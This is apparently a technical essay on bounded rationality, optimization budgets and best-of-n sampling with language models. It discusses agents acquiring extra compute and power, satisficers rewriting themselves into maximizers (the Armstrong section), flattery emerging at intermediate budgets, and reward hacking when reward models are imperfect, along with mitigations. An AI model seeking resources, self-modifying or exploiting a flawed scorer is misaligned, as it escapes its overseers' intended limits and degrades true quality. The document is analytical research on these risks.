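With k = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the first row covers players with 100 to 100 million states, many of whom could easily count the rounds. The proof by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prevents this by occupying their memory, as Yue and Mengrui explain in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. Each player first makes the other memorize something, and later both have to show that they still remember it. Any deviation brings permanent defection. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes such arrangements as fragile because noise would disrupt the pattern.

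The theorem in the second row requires only one player to be limited. For ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, its bound is about 2⁷⁶ states, however much memory the other player has. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* similarly finds that the smaller player's memory is what matters, provided it grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. The two theorems in the table don't settle the outcome between 2^(cn) and 2^(n−1) states, so they don't locate an exact switch point. They also don't show that limited players will cooperate, because constant defection needs only one state and is an equilibrium at every memory size.

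Deducting points for memory use can have the same effect as capping memory. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) points out that a player who plans to defect at the end needs extra memory to keep track of the round number. If the deduction for that memory is larger than the one point gained by defecting, the player does better with tit-for-tat, and *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) shows that mutual tit-for-tat can then be an equilibrium. Deducting points for computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. If randomizing loses a player extra points, each player does better with a fixed move, but no pair of fixed moves is stable.

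These results depend on how the players respond to each other. If one player gets enough memory to count the rounds and the other keeps playing tit-for-tat, the first gains a point. The large loss comes when both have so much memory that only mutual defection is stable. An agent alone in a fixed environment can't lose in this way, because it can leave the extra states unused. Its behavior might still change in kind as its memory grows, but the theorems about the Prisoner's Dilemma are no reason to expect this.

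### Agents that raise their own budget

A limited agent may be able to get more computing power. If the mail sorter can rent a faster processor, the best program for the slow machine may start by renting one. Going from normal to double speed adds 0.105 to the score per letter, and going from double to ten times adds another 0.084. All speed beyond that adds only 0.021 in total. The sorter should stop renting more speed when the price per letter exceeds the gain, just as a program should stop computing when more computation isn't worthwhile. If the processor is cheap enough, or the goal always rewards more speed, the sorter might keep renting more for a long time. Other resources can be worth acquiring for similar reasons, and arguments about power-seeking start from this observation.

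Satisficing might seem to prevent this, because a satisficer is content once it expects to do well enough. Armstrong argued otherwise in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U).

A satisficer that can rewrite itself can therefore reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer, which then does the rest of the work. If the original plan is complicated and rewriting is easy, this is easier than carrying out the plan.

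A reader of the essay supplied an example. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can turn them down to get ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. She has to become a maximizer to meet her target, because she would then turn down the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

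Sally could also commit to the whole plan in advance and turn down the nine without rewriting herself. Armstrong accepts this but thinks it supports his argument, since she would then behave like a maximizer anyway. Other readers objected to the definition of a satisficer. If Sally instead maximized a capped score in which any paperclips beyond nine are worthless, both plans would score 8.5 and she would have no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. The two kinds of agent behave differently under risk. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips is ten paperclips on average, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer but worth practically nothing to an agent with the cap.

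A more serious difficulty is that the definition leaves open which acceptable option a satisficer takes. If a satisficer can meet its target as it is, Armstrong's inequality allows it to become a maximizer but gives it no reason to. Armstrong explains in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) that any choice a maximizer makes is also permissible for a satisficer, but not the reverse. One way to rule out becoming a maximizer is to require the agent to keep its expected utility within a range that maximizing would overshoot. Armstrong describes an agent of this type in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) but says that it isn't directly useful for anything. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* develops a related idea, in which agents try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given target.

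There is little evidence about whether real systems change in this way. In a 2026 forum discussion, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, Jemal Young says that the idea of systems becoming maximizers to reduce uncertainty has no empirical grounding so far, and that language models trained to be helpful stop without trouble when they finish a task. But Armstrong's argument applies only to agents that can easily rewrite themselves, and a model answering a question usually cannot do this easily.

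## Choice when deliberation has a price

To find the best program for a machine, a designer has to know which programs it can run and how long each one takes. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, leave these details out and simply charge an agent for moving away from its default behavior. The agent starts from the base distribution p and picks the policy q that maximizes

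E_q[U] − D(q‖p)/β,

where E_q[U] is the average payoff under q, D(q‖p) is the KL divergence in nats, and 1/β is the price of one nat. The number β serves as the budget, since a larger β makes deliberation cheaper.

Ortega and Braun derive this penalty for deliberation from assumptions about the effort of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The effort depends only on how probable the remaining possibilities were beforehand, rises as they get rarer, and is the same in total whether the narrowing takes one step or two. Only a logarithm has these properties. Narrowing the choice to a set of options with base probability 1/8 takes three times as much effort as narrowing it to a set with probability 1/2. The idea comes from physics, where confining a gas molecule to a fraction P of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to ln(1/P).

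### The best policy at each price

The policy that maximizes the objective is

q_β(x) = p(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x) e^(βU(x)),

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the formula for U(x), which gives [ln(q_β(x)/p(x)) + ln Z]/β. Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy q gives

E_q[U] − D(q‖p)/β = (ln Z)/β − D(q‖q_β)/β.

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence in the second is zero if q equals q_β and positive otherwise, so q_β is the only maximizer.

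At β = 0 the agent keeps its base distribution. As β grows without bound, the agent puts all its probability on the best option, or divides it among tied best options in proportion to their base probabilities. Its policy therefore settles even when options tie, instead of switching back and forth forever. Gottwald and Braun describe the same policies using a maximum KL divergence instead of a penalty, with β taking whatever value makes the policy reach that maximum.

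The three-action system, where A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2, shows what happens in between.

| β | A | B | C | Average payoff | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 60.4% | 12.3% | 0.85 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 1.22 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.6% | 1.56 | 6.03 |
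| 6 | 0.4% | 19.6% | 79.9% | 1.79 | 7.87 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 9.97 |

At β = 3, each nat of deliberation subtracts a third of a unit from the payoff. The agent's payoff averages 0.85, and subtracting 0.45 for deliberation leaves 0.40. Always taking B would leave 0.23, and always taking C would leave −0.30, because C is so rare in the base distribution that always taking it subtracts 2.30.

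B is the most likely action only at intermediate budgets, where β is between ln(0.9/0.099), or about 2.2, and ln(99), or about 4.6. Above that range, C is the most likely.

Other problems have similar switch points. The logarithm of an option's probability, apart from a term that all options share, is ln p(x) + βU(x). Plotted against β, this is a straight line whose slope is the payoff, and the most likely option has the highest line. As β grows, the highest line can only be replaced by a steeper one, so n options produce at most n − 1 switch points. (The program that chose between X and Y had 999 switch points with only two actions, because its estimates swung up and down.) Some options are never the most likely. If the base probabilities of A, B and C were 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the most likely option would change directly from A to C at β ≈ 1.9, and B's probability would never rise above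 23%.

A single threshold for β works across a class of problems if, in every problem, the best option has a base probability of at least m and beats every other option by at least δ. The best option is then more likely than all the others together once β exceeds ln((1 − m)/m)/δ. With m = 0.001 and δ = 1, this threshold is about 6.9. If either the best option's lead or its base probability can be arbitrarily small within the class, no single β is enough.

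Every choice probability in this model changes continuously with β, because it is a ratio of sums of exponentials. But the change can be fast. With two options whose payoffs differ by g, the probability of choosing the better one rises from 10% to 90% as β increases by 4.4/g. If g is 100, that is an increase of only 0.044, which would look like a jump on most graphs.

### Why a trait can rise and then fall

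To find how fast an option gains probability, differentiate the logarithm of q_β(x) with respect to β. The result is U(x) − E[U], so an option gains probability when its payoff is above the current average and loses it when its payoff is below. Now let T(x) be the amount of some trait in option x. Multiplying by T(x) and averaging gives

dE[T]/dβ = E[T·U] − E[T]·E[U] = Cov(T, U),

where all the averages are under q_β. In words, the rate at which a trait changes equals its covariance with the payoff at the current budget. (Biologists know a close relative, the Price equation.) If the trait is the payoff itself, the covariance is its variance, which is never negative, so the average payoff never falls as β grows.

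Other traits have no such guarantee, because the covariance depends on β. Suppose only B involves flattering someone, and B's payoff of 1 is higher than A's but lower than C's. The covariance of flattery with the payoff is then q_β(B) × (1 − E[U]). At β = 0 the covariance is 0.089, so flattery increases with β. It peaks at 62% when β ≈ 3.4, where the average payoff reaches 1. Beyond that point, B is worse than average and loses probability. At β = 5 the covariance is −0.22.

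A correlation measured at the base therefore predicts only the first small step. Predicting the direction at every budget requires comparing payoff levels, because β shifts probability between levels but never within one. If the average amount of the trait rises from each payoff level to the next, the trait never decreases as β grows. In the example the averages are 0, 1 and 0, so the test correctly gives no guarantee. But a small sample may not include the top level. C turns up once in a thousand default actions, so a sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time. In a sample without C, flattery would look perfectly correlated with the payoff.

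### When the base distribution adapts too

Real jumps become possible if the agent can also choose its base distribution. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that faces many situations and needs one base distribution for all of them. The best base distribution is the average of the agent's policies across situations. The average KL divergence is then the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much the action reveals about the situation. Engineers solve the same problem in rate-distortion theory when they compress a signal as far as a permitted level of error allows.

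An adaptive base creates feedback. When the agent uses an option less, the option's base probability falls. Choosing it then takes more of the optimization budget, and the agent may stop using it completely. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows the same effect in economics, where agents who give up some utility to attend to their options consider only some of them.

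A small example produces a jump. A coin shows heads or tails with equal probability, and the agent can see it but has to pay for making its action depend on what it sees. Betting on the correct side pays 1, betting on the wrong side pays 0, and a safe option always pays 0.7. Let the base put probability s on the safe option and split the rest equally between the two bets. Then, whichever side the coin shows,

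Z = s e^(0.7β) + (1 − s)(1 + e^β)/2.

The agent's payoff after costs is (ln Z)/β. Since Z is linear in s, the best s is 1 or 0, and it switches where e^(0.7β) = (1 + e^β)/2, at β ≈ 1.80. As β rises past this value, the agent goes from always playing safe to always betting, and just above it 86% of the bets are correct. The agent's average payoff jumps from 0.70 to 0.86, but its deliberation cost rises by the same amount, so the payoff after costs does not jump.

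The jump disappears if the agent has a limit on information instead of a penalty for each bit it uses. It would then mix the two policies, and its share of safe choices would fall steadily from 100% with no information to zero with 0.41 bits. So even with the same goal and options, the type of budget determines whether the agent stops choosing the safe option suddenly or gradually.

Agmon (2022), in *Root Tracking for Rate-Distortion*, studies a version of this problem in which one side of the coin comes up 60% of the time. The agent always plays safe until β ≈ 0.91, then gradually bets more often on the more likely side, up to 28% of the time. At β ≈ 1.80 it abruptly stops playing safe, and bets on the more likely side 64% of the time and on the other side 36%.

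A system that adjusts gradually can miss such a jump. In *deterministic annealing*, a program changes β in small steps and starts each calculation from the previous answer. Agmon found that annealing from high β downward misses the jump and keeps following a policy that is no longer the best. The update multiplies each option's current probability by a factor, so an option with zero probability stays at zero.

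With more options, an agent can pass through several stages. Genewein and colleagues simulated a shop that recommends a product after each purchase. The ideal recommendation for a given purchase is worth 3 but is useless after any other purchase. The best-seller in the same category is worth 2.2, and the best-seller in a broader group of categories is worth 1.6. As β rose, the system moved from broad recommendations to category best-sellers and then to specific products. Each set of recommendations stayed the same over a range of β, and the transitions between sets were sharp. Like B in the three-action example, category best-sellers dominated only at intermediate budgets.

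An agent's internal categories can change in the same way. Genewein and colleagues also simulated an animal that has to hunt small and medium-sized animals and flee from large ones. Perceiving and choosing an action carried separate penalties. When the penalty for choosing an action was high, the best perception separated only predators from prey. When both penalties were low, the animal could also tell individual small animals apart, because each called for a different way of hunting. It never learned to tell large animals apart, since the right response to all of them was to flee.

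Splits of this kind can be gradual. *The information bottleneck method* considers a system that compresses its observations into groups while keeping what helps it predict something else. At critical values of β, one group splits into two, which are identical at first and move apart as β grows. The behavior therefore changes gradually even though the number of groups changes abruptly.

### Players who respond to each other

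Games can produce branches even when every player has a fixed base distribution. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best, and each correctly anticipates how often the others choose each option. In the standard version, a player takes an option with probability proportional to e^(β × expected payoff). This is Ortega and Braun's formula with all options equally likely in the base distribution.

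Suppose that drivers in a large population each pick a side of the road, and get 1 for meeting someone on the same side and 0 otherwise. If a fraction x picks the left, equilibrium requires

x = 1/(1 + e^(−β(2x − 1))).

An even split always satisfies this. *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (Gavin, Cao and Paarporn, 2024) proves that it is the only solution up to β = 2, and that there are three solutions above that value. At β = 2.1, the fraction on the left can be about 31%, 50% or 69%, and at β = 3 it can be 7%, 50% or 93%. In their simulations, the even split becomes unstable once the other two solutions appear, so the population drifts toward one side, but the payoffs and β don't determine which. McKelvey and Palfrey show that as β goes to infinity, the model selects a single equilibrium in almost all games, but a symmetric game like this one is an exception.

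Among two-strategy games, only coordination games like this one branch. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one solution at every β. In a single round with the payoffs used earlier, betrayal always earns one point more than cooperation, so each player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^β). This probability falls smoothly from 50% at β = 0 to 12% at β = 2, and each player's average payoff falls with it, from 2 to about 1.24. The guarantee that the average payoff never falls as β grows applies only to an agent whose options have fixed payoffs.

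Branching can also make behavior depend on the past. In *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010) studied a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. The number of equilibria varies between one and three depending on the players' values of β. Near a point where that number changes, a slight drop in one player's β can make both players jump to a different equilibrium, and restoring the old value doesn't bring them back.

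Some behavior occurs only at intermediate values of β. *The madness of people* (2023) models a population whose choices change its environment, which in turn changes the payoffs. In one example, stable cycles occur only when β is between about 5.7 and 7.8. Just below this range, the population settles into a steady mix, and above it, the population appears always to settle at a different fixed point.

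Some learning programs end up at these equilibria. In Q-learning, agents estimate the value of each action from experience. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) notes that these equilibria are the resting points of Q-learning when the agents choose among actions with the exponential formula. But β in such a program sets how much randomness to allow, and a programmer can raise it without using more computation, so it doesn't measure computation. Economists who fit the model to human choices estimate β from the choices themselves, so a good fit doesn't show that β tracks mental effort either.

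### Is KL divergence a cost of computing?

KL divergence, like Yudkowsky's bits, doesn't measure how much computation a choice takes. Suppose a system that guesses yes or no at random learns to say correctly whether a 300-digit number is even. If half the numbers it receives are even, this moves it by one bit. Learning to identify primes would also move it by one bit if half the numbers were prime, even though testing for primes takes far more computation. When the right answer is the same in every situation, an optimized base already contains it, so the divergence is zero however hard the answer was to find.

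Gottwald and Braun defend KL divergence as a stand-in for any resource because, they argue, processing more information must always take more of that resource. This is plausible for one method applied to one kind of problem. But the argument gives no way to compare how much of the resource different methods use to process the same amount of information, and the example of even and prime numbers shows how large the difference can be. Ortega and Braun leave the connection between KL divergence and running time or memory for future work.

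Genewein and colleagues do work out the cost for one method, *rejection sampling*. The agent draws options from its base distribution and accepts each with probability e^(β(U − T)), where T is a target at least as high as the best payoff. It takes the first option it accepts, which reproduces q_β exactly. The average number of draws is e^(βT)/Z, and it can never be lower than e^D, where D is the KL divergence in nats. In the three-action example with T = 2, the agent needs about 123 draws at β = 3, whereas the lower limit is 3.9. At β = 6 it needs about 800, and the limit is 234. If it doesn't know the best payoff and sets T to 3 to be safe, it needs 20 times as many draws at β = 3 and 400 times as many at β = 6. (Best-of-n is a different procedure with its own costs.)

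Finding an optimal policy can also be hardest near a critical β. Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems*, argue that the number of steps the standard algorithm needs grows without limit as β approaches such a point. A small change in β there can therefore greatly increase the computation needed to find the policy.

Despite these objections, the table still gives the highest average payoff available at each KL divergence from a fixed base distribution, because no policy with the same divergence does better than q_β. This holds whatever resources a system uses. But a system with a growing budget need not follow the table. If a search program tests C before B, it can go straight from A to C without any rise in flattery.

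## Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n draws n candidate answers independently from a base distribution and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. Developers often use it with language models because it needs no further training. Since the model doesn't change, n is the whole optimization budget. Unlike a search program that can test the best option first, best-of-n can only pick from the answers it samples.

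### When the scorer is always right

Some tasks come with a reliable checker. A proof checker, for example, accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Researchers also call this pass@n. With p = 1%, coverage is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000.

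*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, one model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts, since sampling can't find an answer that the base distribution practically never produces.

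Average coverage over many problems improves more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to very hard problems, which account for most of the remaining failures once the model has solved the easy ones. Suppose p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The average failure rate after n attempts is then 1/(n + 1), which is a power law, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. Ten attempts leave 9% of problems unsolved on average, compared with 0.1% if every problem had p = 1/2.

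When answers vary in quality instead of simply passing or failing, the best score also grows slowly. Suppose the scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that a candidate scores above a high level t is roughly e^(−t²/2). The best of n candidates should lie near the level that one candidate in n exceeds, and setting n e^(−t²/2) = 1 gives

t = √(2 ln n).

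This estimate is somewhat too high at practical values of n. It gives 3.0 for 100 samples and 4.3 for 10,000, while the true averages are 2.5 and 3.9. Either way, going from 100 to 10,000 samples adds only about 1.3 standard deviations.

### The three-action example under sampling

In the three-action system, the base distribution picks A 90% of the time, B 9.9% and C 0.1%, with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-n returns A only if all n candidates are A, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. It returns C if at least one candidate is C, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise it returns B.

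| n | A | B | C | Average payoff | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.66 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1.10 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1.63 | 6.58 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.005% | 99.995% | 2.00 | 9.96 |

B becomes the most likely action at n = 7, and C overtakes it at n = 693. If B is the action that involves flattery, the probability of flattery peaks at about 95% when n = 45. With the same goal and base distribution, it never rose above 62% when the agent instead faced a penalty for each nat of deliberation. The results differ because best-of-n, like Yudkowsky's bits, depends only on the order of the scores. Giving C a far higher score would make the penalized agent switch to it much sooner but would not affect when best-of-n switches.

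For the same reason, the number of samples needed to find the best action doesn't depend on how much better it is. With 4,603 samples, the system returns C 99% of the time, and it does at least as well on any problem whose best answer has a base probability of at least 0.001. If base probabilities can be arbitrarily small, no single value of n is enough for every problem, just as no single value of β is. Even if base probabilities have a minimum, a finite n can make the system very likely to choose the best answer but can't guarantee it.

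### How far best-of-n moves from the base

Researchers often calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the base distribution that scores below a given answer. If no two candidates ever tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability density of that answer by nuⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u under best-of-n is −1/n, so the KL divergence is

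ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound when answers can repeat. If the base policy is a fair coin flip and heads scores higher, best-of-n approaches always returning heads, which is one bit from the base, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-action example with 10,000 samples, the formula gives 11.85 bits and the true value is 9.96.

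The formula is exact when scores vary continuously and ties never occur. It is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is much less than one, because the same answer then rarely appears twice among the samples. Long texts usually meet this condition at moderate n, but one-word answers often don't.

Best-of-n also comes fairly close to the highest average payoff possible for its KL divergence. At n = 100 the average payoff in the table is 1.10, and the best policy with the same divergence would average 1.16. A method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gets even closer to the best possible policy by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for the same average score.

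### When the scorer makes mistakes

Most tasks have no perfect checker, so developers often use a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict how good an answer is. The goal is then the reward model's score, a proxy for what the developers want. The average score of the chosen answer still never falls as n grows, but correctness is no longer the goal, so it can rise or fall.

Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and reward models usually failed to select a correct answer even when a language model had produced one. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from either selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

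Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when extra samples help and when they hurt. If a fraction p of answers is correct, n samples contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. As n grows, both top scores come from further up the tails of their distributions, so the outcome depends on extreme scores even if correct answers typically score higher.

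The effect of the first extra sample is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Two samples give a correct result if both are correct, or if one is correct and it wins, so accuracy changes by

p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

A second sample therefore helps if q is above one half. At very large n, what matters is which group has the heavier upper tail. These two conditions are independent, which gives four typical patterns:

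| Effect of a second sample | Accuracy in the limit | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 100% | Improves throughout |
| Hurts | 100% | Falls, then recovers |
| Helps | 0% | Improves, then falls |
| Hurts | 0% | Falls throughout |

The third pattern is a form of *reward hacking*, in which optimizing a proxy harms the thing it stands for. When both groups have normally distributed scores, it occurs if correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread. Write μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, with c for correct and w for wrong. Using the formula for the maximum of n normal scores, the best correct answer and the best wrong answer draw level when

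μc + σc √(2 ln n) = μw + σw √(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. If the spreads differ by 0.25, n* is e⁸, or about 2,981. Halving the difference in spread raises n* to the fourth power, so a small error in measuring the spreads can greatly change the estimate.

The formula gives only a leading-order estimate of the n at which accuracy peaks. It also leaves out p, which can matter a lot. Suppose only one answer in ten is correct, σc is 1, σw is 1.25 and the means differ by 1. If np and n(1 − p) replace n on the two sides of the equation, it has no solution, because the best wrong answer scores higher than the best correct one at every n from 10 upward. But a second sample improves accuracy, since a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 73% of the time.

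An imperfect scorer also slows progress when correct answers have the heavier tail. Suppose the scores are normal, with a larger standard deviation for correct answers (σc) than for wrong ones (σw). The best correct answer scores about σc √(2 ln n), and a given wrong answer beats it with probability roughly n^(−(σc/σw)²). There are about n wrong answers, so the chance of failure falls as n^(1 − (σc/σw)²), apart from terms that change more slowly. If σc is 1.5 times σw, ten times as many samples reduce the failure rate about 18-fold, ignoring those terms. With a perfect checker, ten times as many samples would reduce a 1% failure rate to 10⁻²⁰.

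### What happens with real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested their account on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, using 10,000 answers per pair from Brown and colleagues' data. Six reward models scored the answers. For each n, the researchers repeatedly drew n of a pair's answers and checked whether the highest-scoring one was correct.

Correct answers usually had higher average scores, and wrong answers' scores usually varied more. Both conditions held in 71% of cases, so if scores are normally distributed, accuracy in these cases should eventually decline, though perhaps only at an unrealistically large n. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, one reward model gave correct answers a mean of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, compared with −4 and 1.4 for wrong answers. These averages put n* at about 22. For another reward model and a harder set of problems, the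 variances were 2.3 and 2.5, which puts n* beyond any number of samples a computer could draw.

Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some problems falls sharply. With one of the reward models, accuracy across all cases rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192, but accuracy among the cases where reward hacking occurred fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Some decline is expected in cases selected for reward hacking, but one this large would not be visible from overall accuracy alone.

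### Stopping before accuracy falls

One remedy is to limit n. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and treat the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. After at least 32 samples, they stop if the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread and n has passed the estimated n*. With the same reward model and a maximum of 8,192 samples, this raised accuracy in the reward-hacking cases from 4.9% to 8.6% and used 28% fewer samples, but overall accuracy barely changed.

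This rule needs no labeled examples, but it assumes that the scores form two groups and that the higher-scoring group is correct. If wrong answers have a higher mean score but correct answers have a larger spread, stopping early could prevent a later recovery in accuracy. This combination occurred in only 1.4% of the cases.

Khalaf and colleagues instead choose n by measuring the true quality of a sample of answers, for example with a more expensive judge. They convert each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, and let r(u) be the true quality at that percentile. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which the slope of average true quality is zero:

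∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

If only B is truly good in the three-action example, the solution is about 44.6, which rounds to 45, the same n at which B peaked.

HedgeTune relies on average true quality having a single peak as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, this average either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, but the theorem is too general. If we move a base probability of 0.00001 from C to a new action, D, which has the highest proxy score, and only B and D are truly good, the chance of a good result rises to about 95% at n = 45, falls to about 6% at n = 5,000, and rises again to nearly 100% at n = 1,000,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

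In one test, Khalaf and colleagues controlled the proxy's errors. They generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and made the proxy match true quality except among the highest-scoring responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower quality. Even when only the top 5% were wrong in this way, careful selection achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. The careful selection used *soft best-of-n*, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A smaller λ makes the choice depend less on the scores.

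A more realistic test used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, which served as the true standard. The small models scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When true quality rose and then fell with more optimization, tuning n or λ recovered the peak. When the proxy conflicted with true quality throughout, the best policy was the base distribution. The method needs true scores only once, but it assumes that new prompts resemble those used for tuning.

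Soft selection has worked less well for robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-n increasingly favored those whose predicted scores were too high. Soft selection among 75 candidates helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

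### Using more samples without trusting extreme scores

Stopping early avoids some bad answers but gives up the chance of finding rare good ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this tradeoff using *coverage*, a measure of how well the base distribution represents a better target policy. Coverage is an answer's target probability divided by its base probability, averaged over answers drawn from the target. A higher number means the good answers are rarer in the base distribution. If the target always gives one answer whose base probability is 0.001, coverage is 1,000.

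Let C be the coverage number, ε² the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the base, and R the largest possible reward. For large enough N, the amount by which best-of-N falls short of the target is at most on the order of

RC/N + √(Nε²),

leaving out a logarithmic factor. The first term falls because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because best-of-N can make a badly scored answer up to N times as likely as it was in the base. The squared error on the answer it returns can therefore average up to Nε².

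With R = 1, C = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the two terms are equal at N = 10,000, where each is 0.1. At a million samples, the first term is 0.001 but the second is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Best-of-N may do much better than this upper limit on a particular problem, but Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems the loss does grow in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors.

No method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than √(Cε²), or about 0.03 in this example. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N gets close to this limit if no answer is much more than C times as likely under the target as under the base. Otherwise, on some problems, no choice of N gets close.

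Huang and colleagues' alternative multiplies each answer's base probability by

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β controls the caution and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy maximizes the average score minus a penalty for leaving the base distribution, as in Ortega and Braun's model. The penalty here is the χ² divergence, which punishes very large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. Extra samples only help the algorithm reproduce this policy more accurately. The behavior therefore settles as N grows, but on a cautious policy and not on the answer with the highest proxy score.

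The guarantee holds for any fixed β once N is large enough, but the best guarantee requires a β that suits both C and ε, which developers may not know. Accuracy can also fall from a high starting point, though never below the guaranteed level.

In experiments with 8,192 samples, the cautious method's advantage over best-of-N depended on the reward model. With a weak reward model on GSM8K, best-of-N lowered the language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model tested, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best β for the cautious method.

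Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the language model. Its prediction error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so the system selects the answer with the highest value of

reward score − λ × prediction error.

Adding a penalty to the reward model's score changes the goal, whereas stopping early changes only the budget. In one case, the reward model scored a long, detailed solution with the wrong result highest out of 1,000 answers. The penalty moved it down to 996th place.

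On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples, so the penalty removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as continuing across the whole range of n, but their table shows this small drop from the peak.

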